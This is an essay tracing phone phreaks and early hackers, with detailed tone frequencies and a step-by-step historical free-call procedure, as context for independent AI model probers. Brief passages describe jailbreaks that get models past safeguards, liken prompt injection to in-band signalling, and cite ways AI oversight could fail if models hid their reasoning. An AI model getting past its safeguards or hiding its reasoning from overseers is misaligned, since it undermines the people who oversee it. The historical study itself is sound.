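# How amateur explorers of telephone networks and early software shaped security, and what that implies for independent AI model probers

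## What makes a technology opaque, and who explores it from outside?

Phone phreaks were hobbyists who explored the telephone network to learn how it worked, mostly in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of them learned to imitate the tones that telephone exchanges used to control long-distance lines, which let them make free calls. From the 1980s on, other hobbyists explored computers and commercial software in much the same spirit, and part of today's computer security profession grew out of their scene. Since the end of 2022, a newer group has been probing AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, from outside the companies that build them.

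All of them study opaque technologies, which are widely used systems whose workings the owner knows or controls far better than the users do. Exploring one sometimes turns up a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone make the system do what its owner meant to prevent. Not every defect is a vulnerability. *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (Rosenbaum, 1971), the Esquire article that made phreaking famous, describes Joe Engressia, a blind phreak in Memphis who noticed that callers in Missouri and Kansas could not reach certain toll-free numbers in New Hampshire. This fault gave nobody anything the telephone company wanted to withhold. Engressia had found a vulnerability earlier, when he discovered that he could get free long-distance calls by whistling.

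The history covers about seventy years. Phil Lapsley, an engineer who wrote a book on the phreaks, said in the 2013 interview *Their only crime was curiosity* that the earliest one he had found dated from 1955, though there may well have been earlier ones. CNET's *Blue and black boxes and whistles, oh my* (2013) gives Lapsley's account of how AT&T, which ran the long-distance network, learned in 1961 that the network was vulnerable and in 1964 began secretly monitoring calls to gauge the damage. His website, History of Phone Phreaking, puts the hobby's golden age in the late 1960s and early 1970s. By the 1980s telephone companies had moved most of their control signals to channels that callers could not reach, and home computers gave curious people something else to explore. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a self-spreading program that brought down the early internet. Goerzen and Coleman's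 *Wearing Many Hats* uses dozens of interviews to trace how hackers won acceptance as paid security experts during the 1990s. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so as of December 2026 this latest kind of exploring is about four years old. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), by Inie, Stray and Derczynski, reports that people soon needed only hours to publish the failures of each new model.

### Secrecy, complexity and rules

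A technology can be opaque because its owner keeps its workings secret. Complexity can also make it opaque without anyone intending it, and may leave even the owner without a full understanding of it. Or a law, licence or condition of access may forbid people from examining it. Explorers need to know which of these obstacles they face, because a single leaked document can defeat secrecy but does little against complexity, and skill does not remove legal risk.

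The early Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T, was surprisingly open about its technology. Lapsley told CNET that a regulated monopoly with hardly any competitors can talk freely, and that Bell published its engineering journals partly to brag. One journal printed the frequencies of the control tones. A phreak whom Rosenbaum calls Al Gilbertson found the article in an engineering library in 1968 and says he had a working blue box, a device that imitates the tones, about twelve hours later. He also says Bell later removed the issue from such libraries. By then phreaks were passing around the list of frequencies, and one had arranged for it to be recorded in a talking book for the blind.

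Complexity did more to keep people out. The network consisted of thousands of switching machines, built from relays and vacuum tubes, which had to route calls across the country through intermediate cities, find another path if the first one failed, and bill the caller. Some 1,900 independent telephone companies ran exchanges with their own quirks. Lapsley claims that by 1962 a few Harvard students understood the system so well that many telephone experts could not follow their work ten years later. A review of his book for RSA Conference, a security industry event, argues that engineers are often the last to know what their own system makes possible, and that pride made this hard to admit at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Lapsley is plainly fond of his subjects and his comparison is hard to check, but it is believable for a system this large. The phreaks spent their evenings looking for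 unintended behaviour, while Bell's engineers had to make sure the network worked as designed.

Rules mattered little at first. It was legal to play with the telephone but not to make free calls, though in the 1960s AT&T was often unsure which law a student had broken. Switching offices even gave Engressia guided tours, where he felt the relays and switches by hand, until the offices near his home in Florida banned him.

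Secrecy, complexity and rules also made proprietary software opaque, but in different proportions. Software companies typically sell programs as machine code and deliberately keep secret the source code, the version programmers can read. But every customer holds a complete working copy and can study it at leisure. *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) argues that hiding a secret or a security check in software on the customer's machine is therefore inherently weak. Scrambling the code only delays discovery. Complexity can hide defects even from the maker, sometimes for years before they do any harm. Software companies also relied on rules far more than Bell had, especially licences that forbid customers to take a program apart.

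AI models are opaque in all three ways. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens once people use the models. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the two averages are hard to compare because the 2025 index used revised indicators and included new companies. Individual cases are better evidence of change. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Developers that let anyone download their models can also be secretive. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their flagship models this way, and they averaged 30.

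AI models are complex in a different way from Bell's telephone network, which engineers designed part by part. A developer trains a model and then has to investigate what the training produced. The developer can examine traces of the model's internal computation, the reasoning it writes out, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) after interviews with 25 experts, concludes that methods that use this evidence largely work on today's models. It also identifies more than twenty ways they could stop working, for instance if models came to reason in hidden internal states instead of in text. So a developer's advantage over outsiders may rest more on control than on understanding. Inie and colleagues note that when outsiders publicly collected jailbreaks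 (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), developers used the collections too.

Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, and a developer can close the account of anyone who tries. This gives the owner of a hosted model a form of control over explorers that phone and software companies lacked. Bell could not keep a phreak away from every pay phone, and a software company could not easily take back a copy it had sold.

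### Who the explorers were, and what they wanted

An amateur explorer is someone who studies such a system from outside, mainly out of curiosity, without being hired or authorised by its owner, though motives vary. Lapsley told CNET that "phone phreak" can mean someone obsessed with how the network works or someone who wants free calls, and that more of the phreaks were the second kind as time went on.

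Curiosity shows most clearly in the youngest explorers. When Engressia was eight, he was whistling along to a recorded announcement when the recording clicked off. It happened again when he whistled again, so he called the switching office to ask why. John Draper, who called himself Captain Crunch, cared about status. He wanted the telephone company to see how good he was and, preferably, to hire him. Those who wanted free service usually started by getting a dime back out of a pay phone.

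Some phreaks also made money. Gilbertson sold blue boxes for $1,500 apiece and took an order for a thousand, at $300 each, from a front man for a Las Vegas gambling syndicate, but legal trouble ended that deal. Other phreaks connected families to soldiers in Vietnam for $5 an hour. Protest was another motive. Some members of the antiwar movement argued that an unpaid call deprived the government of telephone tax. Draper wanted no part in this because he was afraid that the "radical underground" would learn how to jam the country's lines.

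One person could have several of these motives at once. Gilbertson said that the feeling of power was at first more exciting than the free calls, and that the illegality was part of the pleasure. He was delighted that blue boxes were flooding the country, but in the same conversation he said he would be sad if the telephone company disappeared and might go to work for it, even in security. Engressia had whistled to get free calls for fellow students, yet by 1971 he was applying for a job with the company and reporting faults to its switching offices, whose staff got angry with him. These people were describing themselves to a reporter and had reasons to sound harmless or formidable. Rosenbaum could not verify one of Gilbertson's larger boasts, about taking over part of an institution's computer. But the mix of motives is credible because so much of what they said was unflattering to them.

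Later explorers could enter hacking as a trade. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, hackers in the 1990s went from hobbyists swapping information to a scene devoted to finding, exploiting and documenting vulnerabilities. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), 85% of the hackers surveyed think reporting a critical vulnerability is more important than earning money from it, 61% have hacked for laughs, and 48% say hacking helped them get a job. Bugcrowd sells hackers' services to companies, so the 85% figure deserves some suspicion.

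The best early evidence on who probes AI models comes from 28 interviews that Inie and colleagues held in December 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees included professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They probed models out of curiosity and for fun, and to some degree because they worried about the harm the models might do. Inie and colleagues found them through public discussions of jailbreaking, so they had little chance of meeting anyone who kept a discovery quiet in order to misuse it. Some interviewees worked for large technology companies, which is one reason to keep a separate, broader term. An independent AI model prober is anyone outside the developer, paid or not, who tests a model for unexpected, unsafe or undisclosed behaviour.

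### Single mistakes and design flaws

The kind of weakness an explorer finds also affects what the owner can do about it. Arce and colleagues distinguish bugs, which are mistakes in writing a program, from flaws, which are mistakes in designing it. A loop that runs one step too far is a bug, which a programmer can remove by correcting the line. A flaw follows from how people conceived the system, so correcting one mistake does not remove it.

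One classic flaw on their list is mixing data with instructions. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command, between quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database may then run the rest of the entry as a command. A programmer can make this page reject or neutralise quotation marks, but the next page that pastes text into commands will have the same weakness. The design-level fix is an interface that takes the command and the name separately, so nothing a visitor types can become a command.

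The telephone network had this flaw on a continental scale. Its exchanges sent control signals over the same channel as callers' voices (in-band signalling), so they responded to any sound of the right pitch, including Engressia's whistle, even though no part was broken. Gilbertson thought a fix would take a few billion dollars and twenty years, and Lapsley calls it a "billion-dollar flaw". Neither figure is an audited estimate, but AT&T did have to decide whether so large a repair made sense if perhaps only twenty people knew the trick. Prompt injection, in which an AI model treats text in a document as an instruction, looks like a related flaw.

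SANS's *different ways of looking at security bugs*, following the software security author Gary McGraw, distinguishes bugs, which are smaller, more numerous and easier to fix, from flaws, which are more fundamental and cost more to change. A company that learns of a bug can fix it and thank the finder, but with a design flaw it may find it cheaper to deny the problem, watch for abuse or take action against the people who know about it.

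### Three tests of influence

Goerzen and Coleman call hackers "foundational" to the idea of computer security. Such claims are easy to make because almost every system improves after somebody breaks it. Three questions help to check them: did the owner already know of the weakness, did the improvement follow the exposure, and would it have happened anyway?

AT&T learned about the weakness in its network in stages. Bell's engineers had chosen the tones and published them, so they already knew the mechanism. By Lapsley's account, however, AT&T dates its awareness of the danger to 1961, and even then it didn't know the extent. To find out, it built a surveillance system called Greenstar, which monitored some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million. Rosenbaum's 1971 article therefore cannot have alerted AT&T to the flaw. It could still have mattered by increasing the number of people who exploited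 it, since an explorer can make a tolerable risk intolerable without discovering anything.

The order of events is the easiest thing to establish, but it is the weakest evidence that explorers caused a redesign. A redesign that began before the exposure cannot have resulted from it, but one that began afterwards may have had other causes. It is hardest to establish whether the change would have happened anyway, since nobody can rerun the history without the explorers. A record of the owner's reasons from the time helps, as does a comparison with a similar owner that explorers left alone. If the new design also saved money or carried more traffic, the explorers may only have hastened it.

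A small case from Rosenbaum's article shows that an explorer can reveal an unknown weakness and prompt a response without getting it fixed. Mark Bernay, the pseudonym of a phreak who worked as a programmer, wrote a program that read everyone's passwords on a computer shared by several companies. He left the supervisors hints signed "The Midnight Skulker", and eventually a program that would have blocked his own. By his account, they had not known of the weakness, and his hints led them to change the passwords from time to time, which did not stop him. They then called in security staff, who suggested hiring him to look for more flaws, but management fired him and never used his fix.

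## How did phone phreaks learn to control the long-distance network?

Phone phreaks could imitate the long-distance network's control tones because Bell sent them in-band, over the same channel as callers' voices. Bell did this because every line had to carry speech, so any signal within the voice's frequency range would get through. On a local line, an exchange could signal by switching an electric current on and off, but that worked only over short distances and needed an unbroken electrical path, which many long-distance lines did not have. Weaver and Newell (1954), in *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling*, add that in-band signals took up no extra bandwidth and required no changes to the lines.

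Some of Bell's shorter lines already used an alternative, a signalling tone of 3,700 hertz (cycles per second), which callers could not send because it was just outside the range that carried speech. Bell preferred in-band signalling for nationwide dialling because it worked on any line good enough for conversation, whereas the 3,700-hertz tone required certain kinds of line equipment. This compromise over cost and coverage created the flaw, but it was reasonable at a time when few people had the means or the motive to imitate an exchange.

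### The tones

The most important tone was 2,600 hertz, a high E near the top of a piano keyboard. While a trunk (a line between exchanges) was idle, the exchange at each end sent this tone continuously to the other. To start a call, an exchange stopped sending its tone, which signaled the far exchange to get ready to receive a number. When the caller hung up, the tone came back on and the far exchange dropped the call. The far exchange's own tone stopped when someone answered and returned when they hung up. Some older trunks could not carry such a high pitch and used 1,600 hertz instead.

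An exchange could also send a telephone number with this single tone, using seven short bursts for a 7. A faster code sent each digit as two tones at once. The Lenkurt Demodulator (1966), an equipment maker's newsletter, described it as the newest method and noted that its six tones all fell within the speech band. The tones were 700, 900, 1,100, 1,300, 1,500 and 1,700 hertz. Six tones make 15 possible pairs, and the five lowest make ten of these, one for each digit. If the five lowest tones are given the values 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 in order, each pair adds up to its digit, except for zero, which is 4 + 7. For example, 900 and 1,300 hertz make 1 + 4 = 5.

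The other five pairs all include 1,700 hertz and served as control signals. Of these, phreaks mostly needed KP (key pulse), which came before a number, and ST (start), which marked its end. Gilbertson's blue box had thirteen buttons, one each for the ten digits, KP, ST and the 2,600-hertz tone.

Push-button telephones use different tones from those used between exchanges. Phreaks told Rosenbaum that AT&T had done this to deny its customers access to the control tones. A more mundane explanation is that a customer's telephone needs tones that speech and background noise are unlikely to reproduce, and Bell had not designed the code between exchanges with that in mind.

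Bell's engineers worried only about accidental false signals on the 2,600-hertz system. A caller's voice could cut off the call if it contained the right pitch. The receiving equipment therefore compared the energy at 2,600 hertz with the energy at other voice frequencies, and responded only if the tone dominated for long enough. In trials on about 20,000 calls, Weaver and Newell found that higher signalling frequencies led to fewer false signals. At 2,600 hertz, the vowel in "feet" caused more than 90% of the false signals that came from speech. They also tried to identify the causes of 69 false signals on trunks out of New York, and attributed 48 to speech and two to an adult's whistle.

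In 1954 Bell published evidence that a person could operate its signalling equipment by mouth, but treated this as a rare nuisance. Its safeguards did nothing against someone who whistled on purpose, because a clean, steady whistle has very little energy at other frequencies and the receiver could not distinguish it from the real signal. In the late 1960s, students at MIT and Harvard got into the military's separate telephone network and called air force bases. *Phreaking Politics in Modern America* (Bruggeman, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that the appeal lay in "fooling a system that wasn't designed to be fooled".

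### One free call, step by step

Suppose a phreak in Seattle around 1970 wants to call a friend in Denver. This example is adapted from an excerpt of Lapsley's book in IEEE Spectrum (2013), which sends the call through directory assistance in New York, which was free at the time. By 1970 phreaks preferred the toll-free 800 numbers that AT&T had introduced in 1967, so the call below starts with a hotel chain's toll-free number in New York. For simplicity, "Seattle exchange" covers both the caller's local exchange and the long-distance exchange behind it.

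| What happens | Seattle exchange | New York exchange | Billing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phreak dials the hotel's toll-free number. | Picks an idle trunk, stops its 2,600-hertz tone and sends the number. | Accepts the call and rings the hotel. | A toll-free call has started. |
| Before anyone answers, the phreak plays 2,600 hertz for about a second. | Passes the tone on as if it were speech. The phreak's phone is still off the hook, so the trunk stays connected. | Responds as if the caller had hung up, and stops ringing the hotel. | No change. |
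| The phreak stops the tone. | Keeps the trunk connected for the toll-free call. | Responds as if Seattle had started a new call. It sends a brief acknowledgement and waits for a number. | No change. |
| The phreak plays KP, the Denver number and ST. | Passes the tones on as if they were speech. | Connects the call to Denver. | No change. |
| The friend in Denver answers. | Receives a signal that someone has answered. | Passes on the answer signal from Denver. | The hotel has answered. The caller owes nothing. |
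| The phreak hangs up. | Puts its 2,600-hertz tone back on the trunk. | Drops the call to Denver. | The toll-free call has ended. |

The trick worked because of where each exchange's receiver sat. Many trunks had a separate path for each direction, and Seattle's receiver was on the path that came from New York. The phreak's tone travelled the other way, so only New York reacted to it. Washington State Magazine explains that the tone did not affect the Seattle end, which the billing equipment relied on. The phreak could therefore talk to Denver for an hour while the billing record showed an hour-long call to a hotel.

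Starting with a call to directory assistance was riskier than starting with a toll-free number, where a two-hour call was only unusual. Directory assistance calls normally produced no answer signal, so when the friend in Denver picked up, the billing equipment registered an answer that should not have been there. Gilbertson blamed this for a recent series of arrests. He said the accounting computer would try to bill someone for a two-hour call to directory assistance in Akron, Ohio, and the resulting trouble report would go to security staff.

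Besides free calls, the trick gave phreaks access to codes that customers could not dial, including codes for operators in other cities, test equipment and overseas circuits. The New York exchange accepted these codes because it treated the phreak as another exchange. A phreak could also route a call through several long-distance exchanges, or tandems, in sequence. Draper demonstrated this "stacking" to Rosenbaum by sending a call back and forth across the country and then to the American embassy in Moscow. He told the embassy he was testing the line from New York.

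Draper claimed that three phreaks could jam the whole country's network. The fact that each extra tandem tied up another trunk gives his claim some support. Gilbertson, sceptical until he heard some demonstrations, thought it might take more than three. No one showed Rosenbaum that it was possible, and Draper was prone to exaggerate. For example, he said that when he sent his voice around the world, it came back after twenty seconds, but a trip up to a communications satellite and back takes only about a quarter of a second, so even eight satellite links would have added only about two seconds.

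Phreaks could also eavesdrop on other customers. Telephone operators could plug into a conversation to check whether a line was really in use. Phreaks learned the codes that reached these operators, posed as technicians testing the equipment, and then stayed on the line to listen without either caller knowing. Draper's equipment let him do this without an operator, and he admitted eavesdropping once, on a woman he had been dating.

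### Who found the flaw

Bell described its signalling in public long before anyone is known to have exploited it. The first public description of the two-tone code that Lapsley knows of is a 1949 engineering paper, listed in History of Phone Phreaking's *Some Historical Documents*. *Single-Frequency Signaling System for Supervision and Dialing over Long-Distance Telephone Trunks* (Newell and Weaver, 1951) presented the single-tone system to a meeting of electrical engineers in New York. Bell also told the general public about the tones. Bruggeman describes a magazine advertisement that compared long-distance dialling to playing a tune on a musical keyboard, and a promotional film in which the audience could hear the tones.

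The 1954 article appeared in the November issue of the Bell System Technical Journal, directly before an article on automatic billing, so one issue covered both the signaling and the billing that phreaks later exploited. But it treated the two-tone code as a separate system. *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (1960), by C. Breen and C. A. Dahlbom, described the signaling systems together in 64 pages of the same journal. According to IEEE Spectrum, it explained the idle tone, gave the frequencies for every digit, described how overseas calls worked, and included simplified circuit diagrams for making the tones.

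Ralph Barclay, an 18-year-old engineering student at Washington State University, found that issue in the library less than a week after it was published. Students in his dormitory were already making free calls from a pay phone that they had secretly connected to a campus line. One of the students owned the phone and gave callers their money back. Barclay realised that he could use the article to make free calls without the pay phone. Long-distance calls were expensive. Lapsley told Washington State Magazine that a ten-minute call from Miami to Denver cost $5.90 in the mid-1950s, or about $48 after inflation.

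Within weeks Barclay had built a device from a nine-volt battery, a telephone dial and a one-transistor circuit that produced the 2,600-hertz tone. It worked inconsistently, because AT&T was switching from single-tone dialling to the two-tone code. Over the next few months he built a better one in a blue metal case, with keys from an adding machine. He made a few personal calls with it and helped friends phone home, but mostly he wanted "to see where we could call". A friend whose father worked for the telephone company gave him a book that operators used to route calls.

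An AT&T memo that Lapsley obtained calls Barclay's device the first blue box. AT&T knew only about the boxes it had found, so someone may have built an earlier one. But Rosenbaum was wrong to call Gilbertson the creator of the blue box, because Gilbertson built his about seven years after Barclay. The Exploding the Phone website lists newspaper reports of Barclay's arrest in September 1961, and AT&T dates its awareness of the danger to that year.

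Lapsley writes in IEEE Spectrum that the engineers who designed the system and wrote the article missed the hole, as did thousands of engineers who later read the article. Nobody can know how many readers noticed the hole and did nothing.

Joe Engressia discovered without reading anything that he could disconnect a call by whistling. When he was eight, a recording he was listening to clicked off because his whistle matched the tone for hanging up. He was 22 when Rosenbaum met him in 1971, so this happened in about 1957, about three years before Barclay went to the library. A year earlier, a babysitter had locked the dial of the family's telephone to stop him playing with it. He banged on the hook in frustration and found that he could dial that way, because each press interrupted the current just as the dial did.

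Whistling could do something similar on long-distance lines. A whistler could not produce the two-tone code, which required two notes at once, but on trunks that still accepted numbers as bursts of 2,600 hertz, seven short whistles would dial a 7. Engressia's perfect pitch helped, though the equipment allowed some error. Gilbertson said a tone within thirty hertz of the correct one would work. Weaver and Newell report a similar tolerance for the 2,600-hertz receiver, which accepted a band 60 to 75 hertz wide at normal dialling strength.

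Other blind teenagers reproduced the two-tone code by finding the right pairs of notes on a home organ, recording them on cassettes and playing the recordings into the telephone. A phreak without an organ could get a cassette from someone else, and a voice on the tape announced each digit.

John Draper was a skilled equipment builder and an energetic explorer, but others discovered the flaw. A popular story says he found it by blowing a toy whistle from a box of Cap'n Crunch cereal. The whistle did produce 2,600 hertz, but Bruggeman credits Sid Bernay, another phreak, with noticing this. Draper heard about the whistle from Denny Teresi, a blind teenager near San Jose through whom he met the phreaks in 1969. By then Engressia had been whistling for more than ten years and Barclay's blue box was eight years old.

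Even Rosenbaum's article, which made Draper famous, does not support the story. In it, Gilbertson says that "a phone phreak" discovered the whistle, and Draper himself says he learned about the flaw from blind kids who wanted him to build a device. Gilbertson adds that Draper used the whistle to give friends free calls while he was in England with the Air Force. This is doubtful too, because Draper's known postings were in Alaska and Maine, and he left the Air Force in 1968. The nickname probably helped the legend spread, as did Draper's habit of phoning Rosenbaum wherever he went. Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday! Ron Rosenbaum and "The Secrets of the Little Blue Box"* notes that the article made the phreaks overnight celebrities, especially Captain Crunch with his toy whistle.

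### How phreaks found and taught each other

Many phreaks started with the telephone company's test lines instead of blue boxes. Almost every exchange had pairs of numbers, usually consecutive, which other exchanges called to test their connections. Two people who each dialled one number of a pair could talk to each other for free. Mark Bernay, the programmer who later called himself the Midnight Skulker, worked this out partly from old issues of a technical journal. He then found that dozens of teenagers in the Los Angeles area already knew about the test lines.

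Around 1966, Bernay travelled along the West Coast, leaving stickers that invited people to call certain numbers and hear an interesting recording. The recording explained how to use the test lines. Hardly anyone responded until two girls in Oregon told their friends. A follower of Bernay's in Seattle passed the trick to a blind friend, who taught it to others at a winter camp for blind children in Los Angeles. A year later, another blind teenager took it to a summer camp in Vermont, and it spread along the East Coast.

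The telephone company unintentionally helped these groups find one another. In about 1968 it exposed Engressia for whistling free calls for fellow students, and newspapers across the country covered the story. Phreaks in Los Angeles, Seattle, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, then phoned him, and he gave them each other's numbers. Some of the groups had not known the others existed. Phreaks also began calling Gilbertson on the evening his arrest made the news, and they trusted him because the company was after him.

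For months, phreaks met on a conference call that ran day and night. They had found that the internal code 2111 led to an unused test circuit in Vancouver, which connected everyone who reached it. Callers exchanged techniques, listened to one another's organ playing and quarrelled. Telephone operators from Bermuda, Tokyo and London sometimes joined. Many of the blind teenagers were lonely at home or in special schools, and they could find company on the call at any hour. The conference ended on 1 April 1971, when the telephone company replaced the equipment in Vancouver. The phreaks had learned the date a week in advance from the company's internal news recording.

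They also got information and help from employees by pretending to be colleagues. Rosenbaum watched Randy, a blind sixteen-year-old, phone a switchman in Detroit, where the company had closed two pairs of test lines. Randy said he was calling from Tulsa and needed the lines for tests. In fluent jargon, he told the switchman where to find the equipment and which key to move. The switchman moved it, which restored free calling. Hackers later called this kind of deception social engineering. New signalling equipment could not have prevented it, because it relied on an employee trusting a caller who sounded like an insider.

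Phreaks kept written records too. Ed, a nineteen-year-old engineering student, compiled a directory of eight hundred toll-free numbers in more than forty states, and it also circulated in Braille. Newsletters reached people outside these circles of friends. In 1971 the activist Abbie Hoffman and Alan Fierstein, an engineering student at Cornell who wrote as Al Bell, founded the *Youth International Party Line* (YIPL), which later became TAP.

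Bruggeman shows how YIPL presented phreaking as a protest against AT&T's monopoly, military work, role in surveillance and treatment of employees. YIPL asked readers to send in tips and give copies to friends. In August 1972 it printed a diagram for building a blue box. Other articles explained how to fool parking meters, make fake identity cards and pick locks. Hoffman told readers that "every phone phreak gets away with it", which several arrests had already disproved. He also said that anyone could be a phreak without technical knowledge. This was increasingly true, because readers could follow YIPL's diagram without understanding the 64 pages of engineering that Barclay had needed.

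Some people who sympathised with the counterculture thought this was unwise. YIPL's second issue included a critique by the journalist Russell Baker, who pointed out that activists depended heavily on telephones. He argued that if they destroyed the Bell System, its successor might tolerate less fraud.

### Esquire, Apple and the bookmakers

Rosenbaum's article brought blue boxes to a much larger audience in October 1971. One reader, Hoffman, wrote on his copy that the revolution must have this device. Rosenbaum told Nieman Storyboard that he deliberately left out the code combinations. This was a weak safeguard, because the version that Slate reprinted gives the tone pairs for 1, 2 and 5 and states that a Bell technical journal had published all the frequencies.

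Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, got the article from his mother and at first thought it was fiction. He showed it to his friend Steve Jobs, and they found the missing codes in an engineering journal and built a blue box. Bruggeman describes how they sold boxes to students in Wozniak's dormitory at the University of California, Berkeley, each with a slip of paper saying "you have the world in your hands". They made about $6,000. Wozniak later said that he paid for calls to his family and friends, used the box only to explore, and stopped after six months. Even if that is true, the people who bought his boxes could use them to avoid paying for calls.

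Bookmakers had a stronger financial reason to buy a blue box. Gilbertson said they placed bets coast to coast and kept lines open for hours. A $1,500 box would have paid for itself after about 42 hours of calls at the mid-1950s rate from Miami to Denver. Rates were lower by 1970, but a busy bookmaker could still have recovered the cost fairly quickly. Rosenbaum also met an engineer who called himself Alexander Graham Bell and sold boxes to gamblers and political radicals.

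In January 1976 the Wall Street Journal reported on its front page that blue boxes had spread "from Phone Freaks to the Well-Heeled". Bruggeman reports that the paper's coverage suggested tens of thousands of Americans had dabbled in phreaking, including businessmen and celebrities. This journalistic estimate may be much too high. The Bell System counted only 168 confiscated blue boxes in 1976, but that figure gives little indication of how many people escaped notice. The boxes still worked on most long-distance routes because AT&T had barely begun to move its control signals to a separate channel. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) dates the first such link, between exchanges in Madison and Chicago, to May 1976.

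## How did telephone companies respond, and did the phreaks cause the redesign?

Blue boxes still worked on most long-distance routes in 1976, fifteen years after AT&T found the first one. In the meantime, AT&T had tried to keep the flaw they exploited quiet, secretly measured how many people were using it, and built equipment to catch them. It removed the flaw only when it replaced its signalling system, which it also had other reasons for replacing.

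### Measuring fraud in secret

Secrecy could do little to protect the tones, because phreaks had already copied them from Bell's published articles. But it did protect AT&T's attempt to measure fraud.

AT&T started the Greenstar project in 1962 and began monitoring calls in 1964. In *Their only crime was curiosity*, Lapsley says William Caming, AT&T's attorney for privacy and fraud matters, had concluded that the monitoring was legal. By this account, AT&T kept Greenstar secret because phreaks who knew about it would have found a way around it or spoiled the statistics.

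The public learned of Greenstar from congressional hearings in 1975. Three years later, AT&T's magazine published a gentler account of the early monitoring, Gum and Oxford's *Fun with Dick and Jane*. The article says that the equipment tested long-distance trunks automatically and that privacy was "a prime consideration". It also says the monitoring showed that illegal calling was widespread and led to successful prosecutions of major offenders, many of them linked to organised crime. It doesn't mention that AT&T recorded 1.5 million calls, about one in 22 of those it monitored.

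It is unclear how many prosecutions Greenstar produced. Caming told the National Wiretap Commission in the mid-1970s that AT&T had been involved in "the thousand or so cases" of the previous decade, but some of those began with informants or billing records. AT&T kept the tones and pursued the people who imitated them.

### Catching the users

*Death of the Blue Box* (1991), an article in Full Disclosure, a newspaper about surveillance, reprints testimony to the commission about how an independent company, Central Telephone, found blue boxes in Las Vegas in 1973. A computer listed long calls to certain toll-free and information numbers. A half-hour call to an airline's information desk, for example, was suspicious because few people talk to an airline for that long. The company then attached a recorder to the caller's line to check for a blue box. If it found one, the FBI obtained a search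 warrant and waited nearby until a technician reported that the box was in use again.

Pursuing these cases took a lot of work and led to a few convictions. Between April and October 1973, the company gave the FBI about 32 telephone numbers. Five cases led to indictments, and prosecutors declined seven others. In one of those seven, a man had built a box two and a half feet long. His wife used it once a week to call her mother in Miami. Some searches found no device.

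The records identified a telephone line, but prosecutors had to show who was using it. This was relatively easy in Las Vegas, a compact city of low buildings. An FBI agent who had spent ten years in Chicago told the commission he could not imagine the method working in a block of flats. Caming described the financier Bernard Cornfeld's California house, which had some ninety rooms and people constantly coming and going. Investigators could identify one blue-box user there only because AT&T had briefly recorded her voice.

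Later equipment detected the signals themselves. In one method, described in a patent on file at the Canadian Intellectual Property Office, the equipment first detects a "short connect", a brief signal from the far end of a trunk. This is probably the acknowledgement that an exchange sent when a phreak's tone made it ready to receive a new number. The equipment then checks whether the original call went to a number that earlier fraudsters had used, and if so records the trunk and the time.

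By 1978, computers were scanning much of the network and could print a suspect's telephone number almost immediately, according to Kleinfield's New York Times story *Captain Crunch’s secrets, or beating the phone system*. New York Telephone installed some of the latest equipment in the summer of 1977 and had found about 35 blue boxes by the following spring. But AT&T had not equipped the whole network and still had trouble catching people who made short calls from pay phones.

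Phreaks also found new signals to imitate. Rosenbaum (1973), in *Hackers Before There Were ‘Hackers’*, reports from a phreak convention in New York where the main attraction was the red box. Operators had listened to the chimes of coins dropping into a pay phone. The telephone company was now introducing phones that sent an electronic tone for each coin, and the red box copied these tones. Bell was adding another control signal that callers could imitate, about twelve years after AT&T found the first blue box.

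Bell companies seldom used the phreaks' knowledge, though Kleinfield reports that Mountain Bell, AT&T's company in Denver, hired the phreak Joe Engressia in 1977 to analyse network problems. Another phreak, unnamed, told AT&T's magazine that he had repeatedly offered to work as a consultant and had always been turned down. He claimed that AT&T already had equipment that could make 95 to 98% of blue boxes useless, for much less than it spent on security staff. He did not explain how, so his claim is hard to assess.

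### A separate channel for control signals

In 1976, Bell introduced Common Channel Interoffice Signaling (CCIS), which replaced the tones with data messages between the computers that controlled the exchanges. One data link normally served up to 1,500 trunks. It carried 2,400 bits per second in units of 28 bits, of which 20 held information and 8 helped detect errors. In a message, 13 bits identified the trunk concerned.

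Suppose the phreak in Seattle tries the hotel trick again, this time on a route that uses only CCIS. The Seattle exchange sends the hotel's number to New York over the data link and reserves a trunk for the conversation. The phreak plays 2,600 hertz, and the tone still travels along the trunk. But the New York exchange now drops a call only when it gets a disconnect message over the data link, which the phreak's telephone cannot reach, so the hotel's phone keeps ringing. The tones for KP and the Denver number have no effect either, however accurate they are.

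In the same journal issue as Ritchie and Menard's overview, Dahlbom and Ryan write that fraudulent manipulation "is eliminated in an all CCIS environment". Dahlbom was well placed to make the comparison because he had co-written the 1960 article that Barclay found in the library and, as History of Phone Phreaking shows, the 1949 paper that first described the two-tone code in public. Their claim covers only fraud that imitates control signals, and it applies only where every trunk uses CCIS. If a call passed over even one trunk that still used tones, a phreak might be able to take control there.

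The one drawback of CCIS was that two exchanges could set up a call on a dead line. When exchanges sent signals along the speech path, a successful signal also proved that the path worked. With CCIS, the first exchange had to check the path by sending a 2,010-hertz test tone down the trunk and confirming that it came back. CCIS also helped honest callers, because exchanges could no longer mistake a vowel for a signal and disconnect the call.

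### Why replacement took so long

Bell had tried separate signalling long before anyone built a blue box. In 1922 it began a trial between New York and Philadelphia in which one telegraph circuit carried the signals for 30 trunks. The equipment stayed in service through the 1940s, but it was mechanical and expensive to maintain, and few other routes had enough trunks to justify it. Bell then developed tone signalling, which suited its electromechanical exchanges. By the 1960s it had invested very heavily in both.

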